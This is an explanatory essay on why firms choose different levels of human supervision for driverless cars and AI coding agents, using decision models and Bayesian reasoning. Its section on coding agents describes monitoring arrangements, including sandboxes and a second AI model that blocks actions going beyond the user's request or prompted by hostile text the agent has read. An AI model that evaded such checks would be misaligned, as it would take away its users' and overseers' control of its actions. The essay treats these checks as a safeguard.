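# Why competing firms choose different levels of autonomy, and what their choices reveal about risk

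## What firms decide when they set the level of human supervision

An autonomy strategy is a firm's choice of how much its system may do without a person watching or approving, for which customers and under what conditions. Makers of self-driving cars have to choose one, as do makers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks, such as fixing software, by taking a series of actions on a computer.

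Firms with broadly similar technology have chosen very different levels of human supervision. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes in city traffic but requires the driver to watch the road the whole time. BMW and Mercedes-Benz introduced motorway systems that let the driver look away, and both have since been moving back to systems that don't. Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, now starts in a mode where a second AI model, rather than the user, checks its actions. OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, normally works freely inside a restricted part of the computer and needs the user's approval to act outside it.

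Operation is supervised when a person must watch or approve and has a duty to step in. It is unsupervised when no person at the scene has that duty. The distinction depends on duty rather than attention. A Tesla owner reading messages at the wheel is still the supervisor, despite neglecting the job. A nervous Waymo passenger watching the road is not supervising, because passengers have no duty to step in.

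### Capability and autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability, so a more capable agent is not necessarily more autonomous. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Under this definition, developers can raise or lower an agent's autonomy without changing the model, its tools or its environment.

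In one example, an agent gets the same request each time, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy, and only the user's role changes. As an operator, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. As a collaborator, the user splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plans and drafts but cannot take over the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the log and press an emergency stop.

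A weak system can still be highly autonomous. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while a far more capable agent may stop for advice at every step.

Capability still limits how much autonomy makes sense, and Feng and colleagues accept that it influences the choice. They propose to measure autonomy by giving an agent a set of tasks with no help, then adding help in steps until it reaches a chosen success rate. Arguably, this measures how much supervision an agent needs, which can differ from how much a firm requires. A firm may keep a person in place long after the system could manage alone, or remove the person too early. Customers and regulators can tell from the product how much supervision the firm requires, but it is much harder for them to tell how much the agent needs.

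In early December 2026, Uber and Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, removed the safety drivers from their cars in Las Vegas, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. The companies changed how much supervision they required, even though the cars presumably drove about as well the day before as the day after.

### One motorway journey at three levels

The usual terms for automation in cars come from SAE International, an association of engineers whose scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere, in all conditions). Nearly all the disputes between the firms concern Levels 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a driver joins a motorway, switches the system on, and twenty minutes later reaches roadworks that close the lane ahead.

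At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they still have to keep watching. The car may handle traffic cones well or fail to detect them, and the driver has to notice a failure without any prompt. The definition of Level 2 includes no safeguard against a crash if the driver misses it, but makers and regulators have added some. Many cars track the driver's gaze, sound warnings and eventually slow down if the driver stays inattentive.

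At Level 3 the driver may answer email, because the system monitors the road. The driver must stay awake, however, because when the system detects roadworks it can't handle, it sounds an alert and the driver has to take over within seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, what happens next depends on the rules in force. Under UN Regulation 157, which governs such systems in Europe and a number of other countries, the car normally allows at least ten seconds and then stops with its hazard lights on. Stopping is safer than driving on in conditions the system can't handle, but a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous.

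At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over. The person in the car may be asleep or in the back seat, or the car may be empty. When the car comes to roadworks, the system drives through them, finds another route, or pulls over and stops. It has to reach a safe state without human help.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore moves the job of watching from the person to the machine, and the step from Level 3 to Level 4 moves the job of rescue. Neither step says much about skill. The data company S&P Global, in an April 2026 analysis of the car market, described Level 3 systems that until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised its limit to 95 km/h. BMW's newer Level 2 system drives hands-off at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, and recognises traffic lights in town. The lower-numbered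 system does more. It also leaves the driver responsible throughout, which is a large part of why firms find it easier to sell. (The industry often calls such products "Level 2+". SAE has no such level, and the driver's duty is the same as at Level 2.)

### Operating conditions, and the people behind a driverless car

Each of these levels applies only to the roads, speeds, weather and places in which a system is designed to work, which engineers call its "operational design domain". A robotaxi that needs no driver in central Phoenix may need one in a snowstorm, or may not run at all.

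A firm can also control risk by limiting the conditions under which a system operates. It can have a person supervise a system that goes nearly anywhere, or remove the person and restrict the system to a smaller area. Tesla plans to do both with the same cars. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported in October that the company now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only in cars added to its robotaxi fleet and only within that fleet's mapped zones. Owners would still have to supervise their cars on most roads.

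The level of supervision depends partly on the law, so two firms with the same view of the same technology could end up with different products just because they sell in different countries. S&P Global notes that UN rules now allow Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, but that each country must first write them into national law and only a few, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so. Mainland China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3, while the United States never formally prohibited it.

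Level 4 services that run with empty front seats still involve people in control rooms, who help the cars in two ways. In remote assistance, the car's software sends staff a query when a situation is unclear. Staff might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry, but the software keeps control of the car. Waymo has described its own system this way since 2024. In remote driving, staff move the car themselves. Tesla does this with the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Elon Musk said at the meeting on 3 December 2026 that staff currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and that the software to let an owner free a stuck car is unfinished.

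"Driverless" thus means that nobody in the car has a duty to drive, though people may still be involved remotely. A supervising driver has to catch an error within a second or two, whereas a remote assistant usually deals with a car that has already slowed or stopped, and one assistant can serve many cars. Musk's remark concerned stuck cars, so it doesn't establish how closely Tesla's staff watch moving ones. If a firm kept one remote employee watching each car, it would only have moved the supervisor out of the car.

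### Supervising an AI agent

AI agents have no equivalent of the SAE scale for driving automation, and no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Feng and colleagues offer a plainer definition that is enough here, in which an agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment.

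Coding agents are the clearest case. When a developer asks for a bug fix, the agent might read the project's files, edit some of them, run the tests, download a missing component from the internet and send the result to a shared repository where colleagues will use it. A person could check any of these steps, and products differ in which ones they present for a person to check and when.

In the strictest arrangement, the agent stops before each action, shows a permission prompt (a request for approval), and waits. Claude Code offers this as Manual mode, which stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. In the bug-fix example, the developer might face a dozen prompts.

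Another arrangement requires approval only when the agent needs to cross a set boundary. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, describes how the operating system confines the agent to a "sandbox", typically the project's folder with no network access. The agent can read, edit and run routine commands there without asking, but it needs the user's permission to go outside, for instance to download a missing component. These limits hold even if the model behaves badly, because the operating system enforces them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on Codex's use within OpenAI. In its illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user.

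A third option is to review the agent's work afterwards. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files in the project folder freely, and the developer then reads through the changes. This is quick and suits reversible work, but it can't prevent harm from actions that do their damage immediately, such as publishing a password.

Both companies have also built a version in which an AI model does the reviewing. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model examines actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, touch unfamiliar systems or seem to follow from hostile text the agent has read. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool returns to manual approvals, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Trębacz and colleagues' sample, OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that crossed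 the boundary and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

This resembles Level 3 driving, where the machine monitors and a person is the fallback. But a coding agent that needs help can usually wait for its user to return, while a car at 100 km/h has about ten seconds. Handing a problem back to a person is therefore much easier for agents than for cars, at least while the agent's work can safely be left unfinished.

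All of these arrangements depend on users knowing what their job is. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to take over, and others hesitated to give instructions at all because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

### Where the firms stood in December 2026

Tesla runs both a supervised driving system and a much smaller robotaxi service. The supervised system has 1.7 million paying users worldwide, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting that still calls the product "assisted driving". Texas had 420 autonomous Teslas registered in early September, according to a Reuters figure cited in TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. By then, Tesla was running robotaxis without a safety monitor on board in Austin and increasingly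 elsewhere, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

The German carmakers are clearly moving away from Level 3, though the timing is slightly less certain. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes to do the same with its revised S-Class and EQS during 2026. The Codex entry below follows OpenAI's documentation from June. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, confirms that in November the tool still ran commands within user-controlled file and network limits.

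| Product | Who supervises | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis (Level 4) | Nobody in the car; remote staff answer questions from the car | Set service areas in US cities, among them Dallas, Houston, Miami and Orlando |
| Tesla customers' cars (Level 2) | The driver, at all times | Most roads, in North America and other markets where regulators have approved it |
| Tesla robotaxis | Nobody in the car in the unsupervised part of the fleet; staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely | Mapped zones in Austin and some other US cities |
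| Mercedes-Benz | The driver, at all times, in the new Level 2 system | Motorways and city streets; the outgoing Level 3 system let drivers look away at up to 95 km/h on German motorways |
| BMW | The driver, at all times, in the new Level 2 system | Hands off at up to 130 km/h on motorways; Level 3 leaves the 7 Series with the 2026 revision |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | A second AI model by default; the user if it keeps blocking actions | Interactive sessions on all plans; scripted runs and organisations with health-privacy settings start in Manual mode |
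| OpenAI's Codex | The user, for actions outside the sandbox; an AI reviewer is optional | Free to edit and run routine commands inside the project folder |

The firms give engineering reasons for some of these differences. In August 2026 Waymo called the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo named nobody, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read the remark as aimed at Tesla. Engineering can't explain all the differences, though, because one company appears in two rows of the table with opposite answers, and two carmakers with working Level 3 systems chose to stop selling them.

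Three other explanations are possible. A firm may have evidence about how often its system fails that outsiders cannot see, and set the level of supervision accordingly. It may also want to limit its liability, since keeping a person in charge may leave that person, or their insurer, to pay for harm that the firm would otherwise pay for. Finally, firms with identical beliefs about safety may still sell different products because they have different customers, costs and existing businesses to protect.

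## When a firm's choice is evidence of what it believes

People often treat a firm's autonomy strategy as a sign of what it thinks about safety. On this reading, Waymo sends out cars with nobody at the wheel because it is confident in them, and Tesla makes its customers watch the road because it knows how often its software goes wrong. The inference needs three premises:

1. Firms know how risky their own systems are.
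2. They act on what they know.
3. Their incentives are alike, or an observer can allow for the differences.

If all three hold, firms that choose different levels of supervision must have different beliefs about risk.

Firms surely know more than outsiders about their own systems, but they may still not know much. Economists usually assume that decision makers know the true probabilities they face. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, objects that decision makers must learn those probabilities from limited data, just as economists do, and often can't learn much. Serious crashes are especially hard to learn about because they are rare. By a standard rule of thumb, a firm whose fleet has driven five million miles without one can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.6 per million miles. To rule out rates above 0.12, it would need 25 million such miles, preferably all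 on the same version of the software.

Firms may also fail to act on what they know. Sometimes the law limits their choice, as with mainland China's ban on hands-free driving. Sometimes people ignore bad news, and a company with a launch date has plenty of reason to. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann reports a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

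The premise about incentives is the most problematic, because firms differ in how much they earn by removing the supervisor and how much of the harm they pay for. A small model can show how much these differences matter.

### A model of the decision

Suppose a firm compares its profit per mile with and without a supervisor. It estimates r_u serious crashes per mile without a supervisor and r_s with one. Before harm costs, it earns m_u per mile unsupervised and m_s supervised. Each serious crash costs H. The firm pays all of H if nobody is supervising, but only a share, s, if the customer is supervising, in which case the driver, an insurer or the victim bears the rest.

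The firm's expected profit per mile is then m_u − r_u × H without a supervisor, and m_s − s × r_s × H with one. It removes the supervisor when the unsupervised profit is higher, which rearranges to:

r_u < (m_u − m_s)/H + s × r_s

The right-hand side is a threshold. Its first term is the crash rate whose cost the extra earnings would cover, and its second term reflects the crash costs the firm already pays when customers supervise.

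In this invented example, a serious crash costs $5 million, the firm earns an extra $0.50 per mile by removing the supervisor, and supervised cars have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. The extra earnings alone would pay for 0.1 serious crashes per million miles. The threshold is 0.12 per million miles if the firm pays for a tenth of the harm under supervision (s = 0.1), and 0.30 if it pays for all of it (s = 1).

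| Firm | Share of supervised harm it pays (s) | Its estimate of r_u, per million miles | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | Keeps the supervisor |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | Removes the supervisor |
| C | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | Removes the supervisor |
| D | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | Removes the supervisor |

Firms A and B have the same beliefs about safety, and both expect 0.2 crashes per million miles with or without a supervisor. A currently pays $0.10 per mile for crashes and would pay $1.00 if it removed the supervisor. That $0.90 increase is more than the extra $0.50 it would gain, so A keeps the supervisor. B pays $1.00 either way, so it removes the supervisor and keeps the full $0.50. An observer who took their products as evidence of their beliefs would wrongly conclude that B trusts its software more than A does.

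Firms C and D make the same choice, although D expects more than five times as many crashes as C. We can infer from their choice that both estimates are below 0.12, but not how far below.

A firm's choice therefore gives only a bound on its belief, and only to an observer who knows the firm's incentives. Suppose the observer knows only that s is between 0.1 and 1 and that the extra profit is between $0.20 and $1.00 per mile. The threshold could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.40. Removing the supervisor implies an estimate below 0.40, and keeping the supervisor implies one above 0.06. Two firms could therefore share any estimate between those values even if one removes the supervisor and the other keeps it.

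Sometimes a firm's choice puts no bound on the crash risk it expects. If the firm lost $0.20 per mile by removing the supervisor, perhaps because buyers wouldn't pay for the extra sensors, the threshold at s = 0.1 would be −0.02, so the firm would keep the driver in charge even if it expected no crashes. This is one reason to be careful about interpreting the German carmakers' retreat from Level 3 as a loss of confidence.

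The share s also affects how much the firm cares about the quality of supervision. If drivers were twice as bad at supervising, so that r_s rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold for a firm with s = 0.1 would rise only from 0.12 to 0.14. Such a firm has little financial reason to find out whether its customers are paying attention, and its choice reveals almost nothing about how well it thinks they supervise.

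The model is crude because it omits regulators, who may suspend a service after one bad crash, and newspapers, which may cover a driverless crash more heavily than an ordinary one. One way to include them is to raise the cost of an unsupervised crash. If that cost were $10 million while a supervised crash still cost $5 million, the two thresholds would halve, to 0.06 and 0.15, and firm B would keep its supervisors too. The same arithmetic works for AI agents if we count tasks instead of miles, and serious errors, such as a deleted database, instead of crashes. For agents, the extra profit comes largely from users who prefer a tool that interrupts them less.

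### How much one choice should change an observer's mind

An observer who doesn't know a firm's incentives can still ask how probable its choice would be if its product were safe, and how probable if it were unsafe. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the observer multiplies their initial odds that the product is safe by this ratio.

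Suppose a firm with a safe product would remove supervision with probability 0.8, and a firm with an unsafe product with probability 0.4 (these numbers are invented too). The likelihood ratio is 2, so an observer who began with even odds that the product was safe should put the chance at 2 in 3 after seeing the firm remove supervision. In a group of a hundred firms, half of them safe, forty safe firms and twenty unsafe ones would remove the supervisor, so forty of the sixty driverless services would be safe. Some of the twenty unsafe firms may know about the danger and go ahead anyway, and others may have sincerely misjudged it.

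Now suppose competition pushes both kinds of firm to launch, and the probabilities rise to 0.9 for safe firms and 0.8 for unsafe ones. Forty-five safe firms and forty unsafe ones remove the supervisor, so the chance that a given driverless service is safe is only 53%. The observer learns almost nothing from the choice, even though it looks as bold as before.

In this example, keeping supervisors becomes stronger evidence about a product's safety than removing them. Five safe firms and ten unsafe ones still keep their supervisors, so the chance that one of these firms has a safe product falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. This result depends on unsafe firms being more likely than safe ones to keep supervisors. If firms keep them mostly to avoid paying for crashes, as firm A does, safe firms may be nearly as likely to keep them as unsafe ones, and that choice is weak evidence too.

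The starting odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. If only one firm in ten had a safe product, a ratio of 2 would raise the chance that a given firm's product is safe from 10% to about 18%.

### Many beliefs fit the same choice

To estimate these probabilities, an observer would have to know how firms with given beliefs behave, but outsiders mostly see the behaviour and have to guess the beliefs. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Manski describes it as a general problem with drawing inferences from choices made under uncertainty, since one choice may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations.

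Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three care only about their own money, and three care about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the types differ in which offers they expect the other player to accept. With $12 to divide, the selfish types would offer $3, $6 and $6, and the fair-minded types $6, $6 and $8. Four of the six offer half, but two of those four are selfish and do so because they think a lower offer is too risky.

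A firm that keeps its supervisors may be pessimistic about its software, or it may be optimistic but have a lot to lose if the software fails. We can't tell which from the choice alone, just as we can't tell whether a proposer who offers half in the ultimatum game is being fair or fears rejection.

An observer who guesses wrongly about what a firm knows can also misjudge what it cares about. Manski found an example in research on education. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what college would earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, an observer who assumes that a carmaker knows its true crash rate may conclude that the company doesn't care about crashes, when in fact it doesn't know how often they happen.

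One way to narrow the possibilities is to watch the same firm as its incentives change. If a new law raised firm A's share of supervised harm from 0.1 to 1, and A then removed its supervisors, its estimate would have to lie between 0.12 and 0.30, provided nothing else had changed. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference. In its original form, it concerns one hypothetical consumer who chooses repeatedly at different prices. Manski notes that researchers rarely get such data about individuals, and they probably get it even less often about carmakers.

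Another useful comparison is between two products from one company, such as Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis and its supervised customer cars. The same chief executive is responsible for both and has the same records, so a general difference in confidence between firms can't explain why the two products have different levels of autonomy. The difference must come from the roads, the earnings per mile or who pays for a crash, though an observer can't tell from the products alone how much each contributes.

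Manski's remedy is to ask people for their expectations directly, as numerical probabilities, and combine the answers with their choices. Economists have done this since the early 1990s for matters such as job loss and future income. Later work has extended the idea to what people say they would choose. For example, *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Meango, Henry and Mourifie, 2025) uses choices in hypothetical scenarios to help interpret real ones. When the two sets of data come from different people, its method gives bounds rather than exact answers. A carmaker has much more reason to misstate its estimate of r_u than a worker has to misstate his chance of losing his job, because the carmaker's answer could affect its sales and lawsuits.

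### How rivals can disagree without secrets

Showing that two firms had different estimates wouldn't show that one had evidence the other lacked. The economist John Harsanyi was among those who took the opposite view. He argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On this view, people should share a prior, the probability they assign before seeing any evidence, and their later probabilities, called posteriors, should differ only if they have seen different evidence.

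Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, in which each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. In his example, two people have a coin of unknown bias and start out regarding every bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

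Competing firms rarely tell each other their estimates. They release products and publish some statistics, but a product shows only whether the firm's estimate is above or below some threshold. So two firms that share a prior but have seen different evidence can disagree for years.

Firms can also disagree when they have the same evidence, if their priors differ. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two firms have no private data and study the same 10 million miles of driving, which included two serious crashes. The first firm starts with an optimistic prior, roughly equivalent to having already seen one crash in 20 million miles. The second starts as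 if it had seen four crashes in 10 million. Adding the shared evidence gives the first firm three crashes in 30 million miles, or 0.10 per million, and the second six in 20 million, or 0.30. If both use a threshold of 0.12 crashes per million miles, the first removes its supervisors and the second keeps them.

After another billion miles with 200 crashes, both firms would estimate about 0.20 crashes per million miles. So this kind of disagreement should fade once a technology has a long record, and should matter most when the technology is new or has just changed substantially. Waymo's description of driver assistance as a "false summit" could come from its own data or from an engineering conviction it held before it had much data.

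A public dispute between two carmakers does not by itself show that they started from different priors. Some economists treat open disagreement as proof of different priors. Morris, quoted in Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that people with common priors could never publicly disagree, whereas apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman replies that this argument relies on Aumann's theorem, which requires further strong assumptions, for example that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates on it correctly. He constructs cases in which one of these assumptions fails and two people with the same prior openly and rationally disagree.

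A firm with an unusual prior also has to explain where that prior came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues that people who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. If a firm accepts that its optimism comes from its founder's temperament, and that the founder could as easily have been a pessimist, it has no good reason to trust its prior over a rival's. Rivals, in turn, can't easily tell whether a firm's bold product reflects good test results or an optimistic founder. *Public Disagreement*, which models people who differ in both priors and information, finds that in a large group with unrelated priors, public disagreement is usually greater when people can't observe each other's priors.

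### Why the boldest firm is probably too optimistic

If estimates contain random error, the first firm to remove its supervisors is probably the one whose estimate was too optimistic by the largest margin. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups whose members all want what is best for everyone, and in which any member can take some consequential step alone. In one example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Each country estimates the value of doing so, with some error, and acts if its estimate is positive, so one country may cool the planet even if the other nineteen decide against it.

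If p is the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful step to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, provided that their errors are independent. In the main example, p is about 16%, so the chance of a mistaken action is about half with four agents, and the same formula gives 82% with ten. The agent with the highest estimate of the step's value determines whether it is taken, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, even though no agent in the model is greedy or has biased estimates.

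Suppose four carmakers have equally unready systems, and each has an independent 16% chance of underestimating its crash rate by enough to remove the supervisor. There is about an even chance that at least one of them will put cars on the road with nobody in the driver's seat. A passer-by who sees one might well conclude that the technology is ready.

Unlike the agents in this model, real firms pursue their own profit, so the closer comparison is the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues treat this and the unilateralist's curse as having the same structure. Carmakers also have different systems, and the boldest firm may be bold because its system really is the best. If the systems' true quality varied about as much as the errors in judging it, roughly half of the boldest firm's apparent lead would be real.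 Errors are also unlikely to be independent when firms hire from the same pool of engineers and test in similar ways. This reduces the number of separate chances for a firm to be wrong, but makes it more likely that several are wrong together.

A sensible firm would correct for this. Careful bidders estimate what an item is worth assuming everyone else has bid less, and they lower their bids accordingly. A firm could similarly ask how safe its system would be if every competitor with similar technology had judged it unready. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' calculations, where the true value of acting and the errors in estimating it vary equally, an agent acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should require an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four, above 1. A driverless launch by a firm known to reason this way would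 be much better evidence of safety, though outsiders can seldom tell which firms do.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has a better record than the theory suggests, and notes that the original paper concedes that history does not support its advice to conform. This is a fair point about whether bold actions turn out well, but it is weaker evidence that those who take them estimate accurately, since a project can fall short of its founder's hopes and still be worth doing.

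### Selling a technology one calls dangerous

More broadly, building and selling a technology does not show that a firm thinks it is safe. AI companies are the obvious example. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper includes similar remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI and by Elon Musk, who also run companies that are building AI.

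Anthropic has since put such warnings in a legal document. In its October 2026 prospectus, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The company sold $81.3 billion of shares the following month (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026).

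Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026), which sets out how its AI model should think and behave, calls the company's decision to build AI a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to be among those building it. Musk has given a similar reason for taking part. On this reasoning, the decision depends on how much the firm changes the risk, not on how large the risk is. If a firm cares only about avoiding catastrophe, it will build if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it stays out and 19% if it takes part. A firm with the same goal that puts the chance at 1% if it stays out and 3% if it takes part won't build, even though it thinks catastrophe is much less likely.

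So building the technology is poor evidence that a firm thinks it safe. The prospect of profit weakens that evidence further, because a catastrophe would hit the company just as hard if it had stayed out of the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that in a race of this kind the harm from a shared catastrophe does not affect when firms deploy. Buying shares in the firm is also poor evidence that an investor thinks the technology safe, because someone who fears extinction gains no protection by leaving the shares to another buyer.

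The bet is also convenient for a company to believe, and a firm that cared only about money could offer the same explanation. To tell the two apart, an observer would look for sacrifices that only a sincere firm would make. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus with this in mind and thought that it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But a sincere believer in the bet might also refuse to slow down alone, expecting that another firm would take its place at the front.

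The warnings themselves are also weak evidence of belief. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) points out that companies that sell shares have to disclose what could go wrong, and Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. A lawyer would want an extinction warning in the document even if management thought the chance was tiny, especially after the chief executive had talked about it in public. Leaving it out would have been much more surprising than including it. The likelihood ratio is therefore probably close to 1, meaning that the warning is about as likely to appear whether management thinks the chance of extinction is tiny or substantial.

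Road crashes are different, because a firm can avoid them by keeping its cars off the road. A carmaker that launches even though it expects to pay for its own crashes reveals something about how many it expects. Coding agents mostly resemble cars in this respect. The company warns in its prospectus, in a passage Ortutay quotes, about AI systems that take "consequential actions with less human oversight", yet its own coding tool now has a second AI model check actions by default. These are consistent if the warning concerns rare disasters and the default concerns everyday mistakes, such as overwritten files, which annoy customers and lose the company business. In that case, the default is evidence only of what the company believes about everyday mistakes.

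### Whose belief a choice reveals

The discussion so far has treated the firm as one person with a single estimate of risk, which Anthropic plainly is not. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. That colleague, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to the website The State of AI, Hubinger agreed with Coxon and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, so even an individual's decision to work at a firm is a poor guide to how dangerous he thinks its technology is.

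The decision model can handle this, but the result depends on how the firm makes decisions, even when the evidence and the managers are the same. Suppose firm A has five senior managers, whose estimates of r_u are 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40 per million miles, and its threshold is still 0.12. If the most optimistic manager is the chief executive and decides alone, the firm removes its supervisors. If the five vote, the supervisors stay, because three managers have estimates above the threshold. The supervisors also stay if the firm uses the average estimate, which is about 0.19.

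An observer could make the weaker claim that the firm acts as if its estimate were below 0.12. That is often enough to predict what the firm will do next, but it is much less useful for finding out what the firm knows, because the manager who said 0.40 may have been the one who had read the crash reports. Replacing the chief executive could change the product overnight with no new evidence about safety. Resignations can have a similar but slower effect. If the most worried people are the most likely to leave, the average view among those who remain will become more optimistic even though nobody has changed their mind.

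## Private information: what firms know that outsiders do not

Private information is evidence about risk that a firm holds and outsiders cannot see, such as recordings of test drives or logs of errors. It differs from a private interpretation, which is a firm's own reading of evidence that others also have. The two firms in the earlier example had no private information; their estimates of 0.10 and 0.30 crashes per million miles came from different interpretations of the same 10 million miles.

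What outsiders can learn from a firm's choice depends on whether the firm has private evidence or interprets public evidence differently. If a carmaker's engineers have seen something nobody else has, outsiders should move towards their view. If the engineers have merely read the public studies more pessimistically than their rivals, outsiders should follow them only as far as they trust the engineers' judgement. Most choices probably involve some of each, and outsiders seldom learn how much. Google's decision to give up on supervised driving is an unusually clear case because the company eventually released some of its evidence.

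### Google's motorway trial

In autumn 2012, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, recruited volunteers from elsewhere in Google to try its software. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. On their commutes, the volunteers drove Lexus cars onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. The team told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention the whole time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera was filming them.

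Google's autopilot feature for motorway driving was Level 2 on the SAE scale. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had seen motorway driving as a quick way onto the market, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

The volunteers liked the system, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they also stopped watching the road. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. The recordings, which Waymo first showed to reporters in October 2017, included people napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones at up to 56 mph. Krafcik said that a couple of days after the nap, the company decided to work only on cars that never need a person to step in. He explained that drivers who had stopped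 paying attention would struggle to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around them.

The 2015 account dates the trial to autumn 2012, but Waymo told reporters in 2017 that the filmed tests took place in 2013. The trial may have run from 2012 into 2013. Krafcik joined only in 2015, so he was relaying what colleagues had told him about the decision. The 2015 account also gives a second motive, which was to help people who can't drive.

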